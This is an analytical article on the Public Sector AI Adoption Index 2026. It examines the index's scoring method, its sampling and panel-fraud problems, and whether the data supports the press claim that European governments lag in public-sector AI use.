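# The Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026 and whether European governments lag in using AI

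## The index and its claim about European governments

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) ranks ten countries by how their public servants experience artificial intelligence (AI) at work. Public servants here are people who work for national, regional or local government or another public body. Public First released the ranking on 5 February 2026, after a survey of 3,335 public servants in Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saudi Arabia came first and France last. Two days later the broadcaster Euronews reported that European governments were lagging behind their peers elsewhere, a broader claim than Public First had made.

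Public First, a firm based in London with an office in Washington, did the research and produced the index for the Center for Data Innovation. In *How We Help Clients*, Public First describes itself as a "policy, research, opinion and strategy consultancy" and includes companies, governments and foundations among its clients. The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank with staff in Washington, London and Brussels. According to its *About the Center*, it promotes policies meant to maximise the benefits of data-driven innovation and is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a larger think tank on science and technology policy. Google sponsored the project, and ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year.

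The survey ran online from 15 November to 5 December 2025, with about 300 respondents in each country. According to Public First's *Methodology*, panel companies recruited them from pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires for small payments. Of the respondents, 54% worked for local or regional bodies and 36% for national ones, so "government" in this index means town halls and regional offices at least as much as ministries.

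Much of the recent interest in AI at work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or code in response to an instruction. Older machine learning mostly classifies or predicts, for example by sorting incoming mail or flagging suspicious claims. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, are general chat tools that run on generative AI. Office staff use them to draft, summarise, translate and search. Using them without the employer's approval or knowledge, often through a personal account, is called shadow AI.

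### The ranking

Each country's composite score, from 0 to 100, is the plain average of its scores on five dimensions: enthusiasm for AI, education in using it, enablement (access to tools), empowerment (clear permission) and embedding (AI built into daily systems). Public First reports the following results.

| Country | Composite score | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66 | Advanced adopters |
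| Singapore | 58 | Advanced adopters |
| India | 58 | Advanced adopters |
| South Africa | 55 | Uneven adopters |
| Brazil | 49 | Uneven adopters |
| United Kingdom | 47 | Uneven adopters |
| United States | 45 | Uneven adopters |
| Germany | 44 | Cautious adopters |
| Japan | 43 | Cautious adopters |
| France | 42 | Cautious adopters |

Public First uses "advanced adopters" to mean countries that stand out on enthusiasm, empowerment and education, though it describes three different routes to that position. Saudi Arabia promotes AI from the top through a national strategy. Singapore gives its staff standard tools and clear authorisation, while India relies on enthusiasm and its systems lag behind. The "uneven adopters" show patchy progress, often because infrastructure is poor or permissions are unclear. Public servants in the "cautious adopters" use AI mainly in specialist projects and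 rarely in everyday work.

Public First does not divide the countries into groups at the widest gaps in their scores. South Africa scores three points below India and six above Brazil, yet it is in Brazil's group. The United States, an uneven adopter, and Germany, a cautious one, are only one point apart, so a reader who sees only the labels will overestimate the difference between them.

The announcement led with Public First's findings that 74% of respondents now use AI, most of them having started within the past year, and that just 18% think governments are using it very effectively. ITIF (2026) dropped the word "very" in the press release, so only 18% appeared to think governments use AI effectively at all. That wording leaves out people who think their government does a fair job with AI. A version of the release for Saudi readers, Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public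 sector AI adoption* (2026), said that 74% had adopted AI in the past year, but that figure includes people who started earlier.

A third number in the release is harder to interpret. ITIF reported that 80% of public servants find AI empowering in their daily roles, but it gave 79% for places with clear guidance and backing and described confidence elsewhere as far lower. If everyone else was below 79%, the overall figure could not be 80%, so the two percentages presumably describe different sets of respondents. The composite scores are more reliable, since Public First has at least published a method for them.

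### The claim about Europe

The index's reputation for finding that Europe lags comes from a news article. Min (2026) opened *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI race*, published by Euronews on 7 February, by writing that "European governments are lagging behind global peers" in using AI in public services, and attributed this to the study. But neither Public First nor ITIF had treated Europe as a group. Public First placed the UK with the United States, South Africa and Brazil, and Germany and France with Japan. ITIF had described Germany, France and Japan as "risk-averse", but Min applied the description to European nations in general.

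Other outlets emphasized different results from the same data. The Saudi release led with Saudi Arabia's first place, and iAfrica (2026) led with South Africa "ranking fourth globally", which means fourth out of ten. The Connexion's *AI usage on the rise in France* (2026) reported that France had come last in a global index. With only ten countries in the index, each has a rank to report, and "global" suggests a much larger group.

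The table gives Min some support. All three European countries are in the lower half, at sixth, eighth and tenth. Their average score is about 44, compared with about 53 for the other seven. AI use also looks low in France, where about 45% of respondents said they never use it at work. Across the whole sample, 74% use it.

Whether European governments lag, however, depends on which countries they are compared with. The three European countries average 44, the same as the United States and Japan. These five countries, all the G7 members in the survey, fill the bottom five places and are within five points of one another, with the UK highest among them. The whole European deficit comes from comparison with Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India, South Africa and Brazil, which average 57. The gap is therefore between large, rich, long-industrialised countries and the rest of the sample. Public First's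 *Public Sector AI Adoption* factsheet for the UK places it "in the middle of the index", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that European governments are failing.

The index covers only three European countries, two of them in the European Union. Public First surveyed nobody in Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Estonia, the Netherlands or Spain, several of which have a reputation for digital government. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an 860-employee trial of Microsoft Copilot in Helsinki, secure environments where Copenhagen's municipal staff can test AI, and pilots at Norway's labour and welfare administration in which generative AI drafts letters and summarises regulations. The researchers chose administrations that were already integrating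 the technology, so their cases do not show how a typical Finnish or Danish office compares with a French one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, covered more governments in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026). It asked 36 member governments whether they use AI in internal processes, public services, policymaking and oversight. Seven use it in all four, and five of the seven are European: Estonia, France, Latvia, Luxembourg and Norway. Public First did not survey public servants in Estonia or Norway, who might have raised the European average or been as lukewarm as the Germans. Without them, the index supports a claim only about Britain, Germany and France, and even there the national samples are small. Of the 315 people surveyed in Germany, 83 worked for national government bodies, according to Public First's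 *Public Sector AI Adoption* factsheet.

### Four meanings of adoption

Whether a government lags also depends on what counts as adoption, and the index's makers use the word loosely. In its account of the method, Public First calls the ranking an "Experience Index" that assesses the conditions for adoption. In *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, Castro (2026), writing as the Center's director, described it as going beyond adoption to the conditions for effective use, and a few lines later as a measure of how effectively governments deploy AI. Those conditions are different from deployment itself. At least four different things are called adoption, and a country can do well on one while doing badly on another.

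The most obvious measure is staff use, the share of public servants who use AI in their work, whether or not their employer provides it. Public First's 74% measures staff use. Mikalef and colleagues cite an earlier figure from a Joint Research Centre survey in early 2024, in which 30% of public managers were using ChatGPT or similar tools and another 44% planned to. Staff use can grow without any decision by the employer, because anyone with a browser can open a chatbot. Public First found that in workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 70% of enthusiastic AI users had used AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. Staff use may therefore be high because of good policy or without any policy at all.

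The licences, approved assistants and training that employers supply can trail far behind staff use of AI, as France shows. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a review by three state inspectorates for the Prime Minister's Office, notes that the French state's own AI assistant was still in a trial with 10,000 testers. It also cites a study by an association of senior local-government managers, which put the share of local authority staff using AI tools without permission at 40%.

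The gap can also open in the other direction. Where AI was well embedded but enthusiasm was low, 39% of Public First's respondents had never used an AI tool. Information systems researchers have known about this problem for decades. Fichman and Kemerer named it the "assimilation gap" in 1999 and defined it, in a passage Swanson reproduces, as the difference between how many organisations have acquired a technology and how many have deployed it. Counting licences measures only acquisition.

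Public services can also use AI without any employee opening a chat window. Italy's social security institute uses machine learning to classify and process incoming emails, according to Mikalef and colleagues, and has put virtual assistants on its website for claimants. The US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, uses roughly 250 AI models to help review four to five million claims a day. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (Sidhu and Merluzzi, 2026), an article for Georgetown University's Beeck Center, gives that example and reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, about twice as many as the year before. The United States nevertheless scored 45 in the index.

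Min wrote of governments using AI "in public services", so her sentence was about systems built into services. A staff survey can detect these systems only when respondents notice them. A clerk who opens a sorted inbox may not know that software sorted it, and would then honestly report never having used AI. The OECD asked governments instead, and a government can truthfully report a system that most of its employees have never seen. This difference helps explain how France can rank last in Public First's index and still be one of the seven countries where the OECD recorded AI in every area of government it asked about.

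The fourth meaning, better service, matters most to the public, but none of this shows that anyone receives it. Sidhu and Merluzzi argue that governments should judge AI by faster approvals, fewer wrongful denials and shorter waits. They cite Wisconsin, where the department that licenses nurses, contractors and cosmetologists used AI to cut waiting times. It issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. This is the right sort of outcome to measure, but they give no comparison that would show how much of the increase was due to AI.

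The index has no such measure. The closest it comes is the 18% of staff who think governments use AI very effectively, but staff may not see what happens to the people they serve. Cunéo and colleagues, writing about the country ranked last, thought adoption was already under way and that the harder task was to turn it into lasting improvements for staff and users. Few governments can check whether they have done this. Only 10 of the 36 in the OECD's survey reported measuring any impact, financial or otherwise, from their uses of AI.

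## How the scores are calculated and how far they separate countries

### Who answered the questionnaire

Every score in the index comes from the same online questionnaire. Public First drew its sample of public servants from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who volunteer for paid surveys, rather than picking them at random from staff lists. The panel companies, which Public First does not name, ran the survey in translation where necessary.

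A sample of about 300 people can give a rough picture of a country's public servants if it is representative. Across all countries, 42% of respondents were office or operational staff without managerial duties, 29% were managers or supervisors, 11% were senior leaders and 13% were frontline workers. Few public workforces can have three managers or leaders for every frontline worker, so the results probably give too much weight to desk workers and supervisors.

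The mix of respondents from different levels of government also varies between countries. Of the 345 people whom Public First surveyed in the UK, 39% worked for national bodies, compared with 26% of the 315 in Germany and 20% of the 372 in Japan, where almost three-quarters worked in local or regional government. The French sample was 342, according to *France's Public Sector AI Adoption Crisis*, an article by the software company Kiteworks. Some of this variation must reflect how each country organises its government, but it still makes the scores harder to compare. If national staff scored ten points higher than everyone else, the UK would come out about two points ahead of Japan just because they made up a larger share of its sample. Differences in respondents' jobs could have the same effect.

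Before analysing the answers, Public First removed people who finished unusually quickly or slowly, chose the same option down a list of questions, or failed attention checks. It also removed duplicates and written answers that were incoherent or looked automated. These standard checks catch careless respondents and crude bots, but they would not catch an attentive person who falsely claimed to work for a public body. Public First describes no check of respondents' employment and does not report how many people it removed.

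Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches official figures for the population. When Google commissioned Public First to poll UK adults in the spring of 2026, the firm weighted the results by age, gender, region and socio-economic group and published the full tables (Walkden, *New Polling for Google UK*, 2026). The index's methodology mentions no weighting, perhaps because comparable figures on the public workforce of ten countries would be harder to find. Without weighting, a country's score depends on who happened to answer.

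### From answers to a score

Public First converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for conditions that favour AI adoption. Its methodology does not give the conversion for each question. For a statement with five possible responses, the usual method would be to give 0 for strong disagreement, 0.5 for the middle option and 1 for strong agreement. Naming a barrier, such as data security, lowers a respondent's score. On workplace rules for AI, the answer that they strike the right balance scores highest, and both "too restrictive" and "too lenient" score lower. Public First combines some related questions into a count, such as the number of kinds of support a respondent reports.

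It then averages each respondent's answers within each of the five dimensions. The composite score gives the dimensions equal weight:

Composite score = (enthusiasm + education + enablement + empowerment + embedding) / 5

The last step is to average over all respondents in a country and express the result on a scale from 0 to 100. For France, the calculation is (46 + 46 + 42 + 39 + 36) / 5 = 41.8, which Public First publishes as 42. The same method reproduces the other nine composite scores.

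If answers are converted to scores in the usual way, someone who chose the middle option throughout would score 50, so France's score of 42 puts its average respondent slightly on the unfavourable side of neutral. The score is not the percentage of French public servants who use AI, or of some programme that France has completed.

The index weights its dimensions equally, so a question counts for more in a dimension with fewer questions. Each question determines 5% of the composite score in a dimension with four questions and 2% in a dimension with ten. Public First does not publish the number of questions in each dimension or explain how it scored "don't know" answers. The scoring of those answers could affect Germany's score, because Public First found that 32% of respondents there were unsure what policies or guidance their workplace had on AI.

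The name "Experience Index" fits the calculation better than the published title. None of the five dimensions measures the share of staff who use AI, and the index does not count licences, systems or completed tasks. Enablement covers whether staff have approved tools and rely on them instead of personal accounts, so an official who uses ChatGPT every day on a private login could lower a country's score. Embedding comes closest to measuring deployment, but it is based on what employees believe about their organisation's systems.

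### The five dimensions

Public First gives these scores for each dimension:

| Country | Enthusiasm | Education | Enablement | Empowerment | Embedding | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 79 | 68 | 55 | 69 | 60 | 66 |
| Singapore | 65 | 61 | 50 | 61 | 53 | 58 |
| India | 71 | 63 | 48 | 59 | 50 | 58 |
| South Africa | 63 | 59 | 49 | 54 | 50 | 55 |
| Brazil | 60 | 54 | 41 | 46 | 44 | 49 |
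| United Kingdom | 47 | 51 | 47 | 49 | 42 | 47 |
| United States | 43 | 50 | 45 | 46 | 39 | 45 |
| Germany | 49 | 49 | 41 | 42 | 37 | 44 |
| Japan | 51 | 43 | 44 | 39 | 37 | 43 |
| France | 46 | 46 | 42 | 39 | 36 | 42 |

France is in sole last place on only one dimension, embedding, where it trails by a single point. It ties with Japan for last on empowerment. The United States is last on enthusiasm, Japan on education, and Germany and Brazil on enablement. France ranks last overall because its scores are consistently low, while the countries just above it each score slightly higher on at least one dimension.

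Countries differ much more on some dimensions than on others. Enthusiasm scores range over 36 points, from 43 to 79, while enablement scores range over only 14. Enthusiasm therefore affects the ranking far more than enablement, although the formula weights them equally. For example, India's composite score is 11 points higher than the UK's. The two countries are only one point apart on enablement, but India leads by 24 points on enthusiasm, which accounts for almost half of the gap in their composite scores.

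The three European countries trail the five outside the G7 by 13 points overall, but the gap is 20 points on enthusiasm, 14 on empowerment, 13 on embedding, 12 on education and only 5 on enablement. Europeans in this sample were much less enthusiastic about AI than respondents in those five countries, but had only slightly less access to approved tools and support. Readers of a headline about governments lagging would expect the reverse, with a larger gap in tools and support than in enthusiasm. Enthusiasm is also the dimension that national differences in how people answer survey scales could most easily distort.

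Public First's written descriptions make small differences in score look larger. On education, the UK scores 51 and Germany 49, but Public First describes training as "increasingly available" in the UK and "limited, low quality, or absent" in Germany. On enthusiasm, Germany scores 49 and the UK 47. Public First describes German staff as having mixed views that recognise possible benefits, and British staff as approaching AI with "scepticism or concern".

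Some of Public First's descriptions of countries contradict their scores, and where they do, the table is the better guide. Public First praises the United States for a "strong enablement score" of 45 but describes the UK's enablement score of 47 as weak. In the German factsheet, it calls Germany's education score the lowest in the index, although Japan and France score lower.

### Changing the recipe

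Public First could reasonably have combined the answers in other ways. It could have left out enthusiasm, which is a staff attitude and arguably a poor measure of what a government has done. Someone interested mainly in tools and systems might keep only enablement and embedding. The next table gives the averages for these alternatives, calculated from the published dimension scores.

| Country | All five dimensions | Without enthusiasm | Enablement and embedding only |
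|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 66.2 | 63.00 | 57.5 |
| Singapore | 58.0 | 56.25 | 51.5 |
| India | 58.2 | 55.00 | 49.0 |
| South Africa | 55.0 | 53.00 | 49.5 |
| Brazil | 49.0 | 46.25 | 42.5 |
| United Kingdom | 47.2 | 47.25 | 44.5 |
| United States | 44.6 | 45.00 | 42.0 |
| Germany | 43.6 | 42.25 | 39.0 |
| Japan | 42.8 | 40.75 | 40.5 |
| France | 41.8 | 40.75 | 39.0 |

If the enthusiasm score is excluded, France and Japan tie for last place at 40.75, and the UK overtakes Brazil to come fifth. On enablement and embedding alone, France ties for last with Germany at 39, and Japan ranks above them. On education and empowerment alone, France is no longer last, averaging 42.5 to Japan's 41. But that result depends on selecting particular dimensions, and dropping any single dimension other than enthusiasm still leaves France alone in last place.

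In all these versions, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India and South Africa take the top four places. Brazil and the UK come next, followed by the United States, Germany, Japan and France in varying order. The broad pattern therefore does not depend on how the scores are calculated, although several individual ranks do. Europe still trails the five countries outside the G7, but the gap shrinks from 13 points to about 11 when enthusiasm is excluded and to 9 when only enablement and embedding are counted.

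### Sampling error

Even with a perfect scoring method, a different 300 respondents would have produced slightly different scores. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of respondents and how much their scores vary. The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. Public First publishes neither a standard deviation nor a margin of error, so any estimate of the sampling error requires an assumption about the spread.

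A standard deviation of 20 points is plausible for a scale from 0 to 100. It would mean that about two-thirds of French respondents scored between 22 and 62. If the samples were random, the 95% margin of error on the gap between France and Germany would be

1.96 × 20 × √(1/342 + 1/315) ≈ 3 points.

Germany's measured lead over France is 2 points, or 1.8 before rounding. Given the margin of error, this is compatible with anything from a German lead of about five points to a French lead of about one. The gap would exceed its margin of error only if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 12, which would require respondents in each country to have unusually similar scores.

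France's last place is even less certain relative to Japan, which scored one point higher. If the two countries' public servants were identical on average, chance would produce a gap of a point or more about half the time. The 2.8-point gap between France and the United States is also within the margin. On these assumptions, the UK's lead of more than five points over France is too large to be due to chance. Its lead over Germany is just outside the margin, while its lead over the United States is within it.

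Percentages also have a margin of error. About 45% of French respondents had never used AI at work, with a margin of about 5 points, so the true share could be anywhere between 40% and 50%. Public First put the figure for Japan at three in ten, with a similar margin. The 15-point difference between the two countries is about twice what chance would explain, so France looks different from Japan on this question about use, even though their composite scores barely differ.

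The margins of error widen quickly for smaller groups. For the 83 German respondents from national bodies, a figure near 50% would have a margin of about 11 points. This survey would therefore be very weak evidence for any claim about federal ministries in Berlin.

### What opt-in panels add to the error

These formulas assume that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a particular French official belonged to one of the panels and answered this questionnaire, so the margins above describe a best case. In *Reporting on Opinion Polls in the Mass Media*, the committee of the European Survey Research Association (ESRA), which represents survey methodologists, warned journalists that standard margins of error are "impossible to calculate" for such samples (ESRA Committee, 2026). More respondents do not help, because a larger sample recruited the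 same way can be just as unrepresentative.

For opt-in surveys, some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", which looks like a margin of error but depends on a statistical model of who took part. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) urges caution with these too. According to its *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023), the model's assumptions may be hard to verify, and no single margin can cover every source of error in a poll.

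The ESRA Committee also lists four facts that an agency should disclose before anyone reports its results: who was eligible to take part, how it selected participants, how many people it invited and how many it surveyed. Public First's methodology covers all of these except the number invited. By the Committee's standard, the media should therefore not report the results, though the statement concerns opinion polls and makes some allowance for groups that are very hard to sample at random. Public servants are not a hidden group, since their employers know who they are, but a random sample in ten countries would require a great many employers to cooperate.

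The most direct way to measure the errors is to ask panel members questions that have reliable official answers. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three opt-in samples and three randomly recruited panels of American adults with official figures on 28 subjects, including voting, health, work and family life. The opt-in samples were wrong by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the random panels by 2.6.

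The errors varied widely around that average. All three opt-in samples came close to the official figures on citizenship and the 2020 presidential vote, but they underestimated the share of adults who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points and overestimated the share receiving food stamps by 16. An employment error that large is worrying for a survey that selects people by their job. However, Pew's samples covered all adults in one country, so its figures don't necessarily apply to public servants in ten countries.

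Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025) also compared opt-in and random surveys with population figures. Opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate for single quantities, such as the share of people with some characteristic, but the difference was smaller for relationships between quantities. A country's composite score is a single quantity. Rohr and colleagues were struck by how much the opt-in surveys differed from one another, given that three of them came from the same panel. Weighting made the opt-in surveys somewhat more accurate, so its apparent absence from the index is a weakness.

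Panels also attract people who lie or click at random to collect the payment, which can distort the results. In a recent British case, the polling company YouGov surveyed churchgoing for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, and found that monthly attendance had risen from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. The Society published the result as evidence of a religious revival. YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study* explains that when the company re-examined the data, it found enough fraudulent respondents to change the key result by a few points. YouGov had not applied some of its own anti-fraud measures properly.

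The Bible Society withdrew the study in March 2026. Surveys based on random samples had shown no revival, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, and in one of them the share of adults who were churchgoing Christians fell from 12% to 9% over the same years. YouGov says fraud does more harm in hard-to-reach groups, because panels contain fewer genuine members of these groups and fraudsters expect more surveys and rewards if they claim to belong to them. Public servants are much more common than young churchgoers, but they are still a minority that people can falsely claim to belong to.

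False answers can push a country's score in one direction instead of cancelling out. Pew Research Center found that young members of opt-in panels are much more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the truth, and in one of its studies 12% of them claimed a licence to pilot a nuclear submarine. In the index, people who agree with everything would report training, approved tools and helpful leaders, which would mostly raise their country's score. If 10% of a country's respondents were bogus and averaged 70, a true score of 42 would come out as almost 45, enough to lift France from last place to level with the United States.

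AI has made survey fraud harder to detect. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), a talk at AAPOR's annual conference, cited a study by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI-generated responses in 6% to about 20% of cases on most of the panels it tested, and in 41% on one. Langer said researchers must keep replacing the trick questions they use to catch fraud as AI models improve. Public First screened for answers that looked automated, but outsiders don't know which panels it used or how many answers it rejected, so they can't tell how well the screening worked.

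If panel members in every country were unusually keen on technology to the same degree, all ten scores would be too high by a similar amount and the ranking would hardly change. But panel companies recruit differently from country to country, and people who answer online surveys may be less typical in India or South Africa, where fewer people are online, than in Germany. This difference would exaggerate Europe's deficit.

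Fraud is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose that public servants in Saudi Arabia, Singapore, India, South Africa and Brazil really scored 44, like the Europeans, and that bogus respondents averaged 90. More than a quarter of the respondents across those five countries would have to be bogus to produce the average of 57 that Public First found. One country's panel might contain that many bogus respondents, but probably not all five.

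## What public servants in France, Germany and the UK said

Public First also published a factsheet for each country with some of the answers behind the scores. These answers are easier to interpret than a composite score because each one concerns a single question. But the national samples are small, with 342 people in France, 315 in Germany and 345 in the UK. The margin of error is about 5 points for a single percentage and, at best, 7 or 8 points for a difference between two of these countries.

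The French answers below come from an article by Kiteworks promoting the company's software for controlling the data that staff put into AI tools. Kiteworks has a commercial interest in making French offices look poorly managed, but Min reported the same shares for people who never use AI and for investment in tools, and Public First's other factsheets give the same figure for French optimism.

Public First highlighted answers to different questions for each country. For example, it gave no figure for the share of British public servants who have never used AI at work. The table shows the questions with published answers for at least two of the three countries.

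| Answer | France | Germany | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic about AI in the public sector | 33% | 46% | 43% |
| Never used AI at work | about 45% | over a third | – |
| Organisation has invested in AI tools | 27% | 30% | – |
| Received no AI training | 66% | over half | 54% |
| Unsure about the workplace's AI policy | over 2 in 5 | 32% | – |
| Unclear what they may use AI for | over a third | – | about 2 in 5 |
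| Leaders give no clear direction on AI | over half | over half | 46% |
| Workplace makes it hard to use AI where it would help | nearly a third | over a third | – |

### France

French public servants were the least optimistic about AI in the ten countries. The next lowest share of optimists was in Japan, at 40%, and the highest was in Saudi Arabia, at 95%. Just over half of the French respondents had used AI at work at least once, which is hard to reconcile with Public First's description of AI in France, Germany and Japan as limited to specialist projects. Most of the French users are presumably ordinary office staff who have tried a chat tool, perhaps only a few times.

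More than half of the French respondents said AI use had stagnated or declined over the past year. Kiteworks concluded that the workforce is "disengaging", but this figure combines people who saw a decline with people who saw no change. Someone who has never used AI would naturally report no change, and the French sample contained enough such people to account for most of those answers.

Many French public servants also see little in their own jobs that AI could do. Kiteworks reports that 31% believed AI could do none of their work, and 44% said only a small part of it could benefit. Kiteworks treats this as a "perception gap" that training should close, but some of these respondents may be right. According to *AI and the public administration* (2026), a report by IGAS, France's social affairs inspectorate, and two other state inspectorates, half of French public officials have very little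 exposure to AI, meaning that AI could perform or change few of their tasks. This group includes teachers during lessons and police officers on patrol. Another quarter, including nurses and social workers, have slightly more exposure. The inspectorates say AI could still save these people time on related tasks, such as paperwork.

Frontline jobs probably explain only part of the French scepticism. Frontline workers made up 13% of Public First's respondents across the ten countries. If the French sample was similar, more than half of the French respondents who saw no use for AI had other jobs.

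The low French figure for investment, 27%, may also understate how many organisations have bought AI tools, because it measures what employees know about spending. Employees may be unaware of licences that another department holds, though they would also get little benefit from those tools. Public First found that where permission to use AI was unclear, many people were unsure whether their organisation had invested in AI tools.

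Two-thirds of the French respondents had received no AI training. In a separate online survey by the French government, modernisation.gouv.fr's *Enquête agents sur l'arrivée de l'IA au travail* (2026), lack of training was one of the three main obstacles to using AI, along with poorly performing tools and reluctance among staff. The survey ran from January to April 2026 and covered 1,867 people, all of whom had already encountered AI tools at work. Of those who gave their civil service grade, 84% were in the top two, so they were hardly typical of French public servants. Their complaint about the tools is still informative, since people who have never used AI are unlikely to raise it. If France gives more of its staff access to AI, more of them may start to complain about how well it works.

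Kiteworks also warned that conditions in France encourage shadow AI, but gave no figure for how many French respondents had hidden their use. It relied instead on Public First's results for enthusiastic AI users with poor access to approved tools across all ten countries. The warning is plausible, given the separate estimate that 40% of French local authority staff use AI tools without permission, but Public First's published French results do not establish it.

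### A wrong figure about France

Min wrote in the press that 74% of French public servants said AI could not perform any part of their work. That figure is almost certainly a mistake. Kiteworks reported 31%.

The 74% figure is also hard to reconcile with another in Min's article, that about 45% of French respondents never use AI at work. If both figures were right, at least 29% of the whole sample would use AI at work while believing that it could do no part of their work. A few people might give such answers after a disappointing experiment, but probably not more than a quarter of the sample.

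Most likely, someone added the people who said "nothing" to those who said "only a small part", then described the total as if everyone had said "nothing". The two published percentages add up to 75% rather than 74%, but rounding could explain the difference. Min may instead have confused the figure with the share of public servants in all ten countries who use AI, which is also 74% and appears earlier in her article.

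The mistake makes French public servants sound far more dismissive of AI than they were. At least 44% thought AI could help with some of their work, and the share could be as high as 69%, depending on how many of the rest answered "don't know". The Connexion repeated the 74% figure to its readers in France. It also dated the index to 7 February, two days late, probably because Min's article of that date said it was "released today".

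### Germany

German respondents were more optimistic than the French. Although over a third had never used AI at work, 62% felt confident using AI tools. A majority (57%) thought AI was unlikely to lead to staff cuts.

Public First sees a "disconnect" between what German public servants can do with AI and what their organisations enable them to do. The percentages it gives don't show this. All of the 62% who are confident could already have used AI at work, since only 35% of respondents never have. To show a disconnect, Public First would need to report how many confident respondents had never used AI at work.

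Other answers are better evidence that German employers are part of the problem. Some 44% of respondents said their organisation did not provide the resources they needed to use AI effectively, such as tools, training and guidance. Only 30% reported investment in AI tools, which Public First says is less than half the level in leading countries. Most also thought that their team, department or organisation, including its senior staff, was not using AI effectively.

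When Public First asked what would encourage them to use AI more, Germans most often chose assurance about data privacy and security (38%) and clear guidance on using AI in the public sector (37%). Public First links such answers to a German culture of compliance and the country's data protection law. However, half of all respondents named data security or privacy as a barrier, and Public First describes this as consistent across all ten countries. Concern about data therefore does little to explain why Germany scores lower than Singapore.

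Public First claims that unclear rules in Germany discourage people from using AI at all, instead of driving them to use it secretly. Its evidence is that most German respondents said they had never used AI at work without their manager's knowledge or through a personal account. In India, by contrast, it found that over 70% had at least once used AI without their manager knowing.

The two countries seem to differ, but "most" could be true even if there was a lot of secret AI use in Germany. Over a third of the German sample never use AI at work, so they have no use to hide. If another sixth used AI and were always open about it, these two groups would make up most of the sample, even if everyone else had hidden their use at some point.

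Such wording can be misleading, as the Japanese results show. Public First writes that "the great majority" of Japanese respondents had never used AI without their manager's knowledge or through a personal login. But in its chart, only 55% and 56% had never done these things, and around 40% had done each at least once. Since three in ten Japanese respondents had never used AI at work, more than half of those who had used it must have done so without their manager's knowledge or through a personal login.

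Public First gives no exact figure for Germany, so its claim about unclear rules is a reasonable guess. People may also be reluctant to admit in a survey that they hid something from their manager, especially in a work culture that takes rules seriously.

Min made hidden use of AI sound more general than Public First found. She wrote that 70% of employees who actively use AI in organisations with limited AI guidance do so without their employers knowing. Public First's 70% applied only to enthusiastic users in workplaces with poor access to tools and support, which is different from limited guidance. If Min's wording were right, Germany would have a lot of hidden use, since many of its public servants are unsure of the rules, but Public First concluded the opposite.

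More than half of the German respondents had received no AI training. Even so, Germany does not have the lowest education score in the index, although Public First mistakenly claims in the factsheet that it does.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, Public First found that AI use was growing but still fairly basic. About 60% of respondents said their use had increased over the past year. They mostly used it for tasks such as drafting and analysis. Only 26% used AI to improve workflows, and 17% for advanced or technical tasks.

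The equivalent figure for advanced or technical tasks in Saudi Arabia was 79%. The 62-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to believe that four-fifths of any country's public servants do advanced technical work with AI. Respondents in the two countries may have had different ideas of what counts as advanced.

About two-thirds of British respondents believed AI could save time, 60% said it was easy to use and 52% said it was effective. But 63% said they knew only "a little" or "nothing at all" about AI, so many of these opinions must come from people who know little about it. More than two in five were not confident they could use AI tools effectively.

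Only 37% of respondents had received any AI training, while 54% had received none and the rest didn't know. Of those with training, 75% found AI easy to use, compared with 60% overall, which implies about 51% among the other respondents. Public First concludes that training makes a difference. It may well, but people who already found AI easy may also have been more likely to take a course. British public servants were most likely to learn about AI from colleagues, and 44% said that training felt like an afterthought in their organisation. The survey took place before the government announced a national AI skills programme, so the answers can't reflect any benefit from it.

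Almost half of respondents also said that leaders did not provide clear guidance on how to use AI, and about two in five were unsure what they were allowed to use it for or whether their current use complied with workplace policy. People without clear rules might avoid AI or use it for small tasks that seem safe, which would fit the pattern of growing but basic use.

Public First is inconsistent about the UK's main problem. It says in its factsheet that the challenge is "not infrastructure or access, but weak enablement", but it defines enablement mostly as access to approved tools and support. The same factsheet describes access to tools as uneven across departments. It also says that the UK "scores highly" for education, but lists education among the country's lower scores. The UK ranks sixth out of ten on education, so "middling" would be more accurate.

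Only 39% of UK respondents described AI as empowering. This casts further doubt on the claim in ITIF's press release *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) that 80% of public servants find AI empowering, which Min repeated as a global finding. For the overall figure to reach 80%, the other nine countries would have to average about 85%, yet fewer than half of respondents in France, Germany, Japan and the United States were even optimistic about AI in the public sector. The 80% almost certainly describes a group more favourable to AI than respondents as a whole.

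### Similarities and differences

In France, Germany and the UK, fewer than half of respondents were optimistic about AI in the public sector, and most had received no training. Around half or more said their leaders failed to give clear direction. Respondents elsewhere reported similar problems. In Japan, 59% had received no formal training and 47% were unclear about what they could use AI for. In the United States, only 41% were optimistic, slightly below the figures for Germany and the UK.

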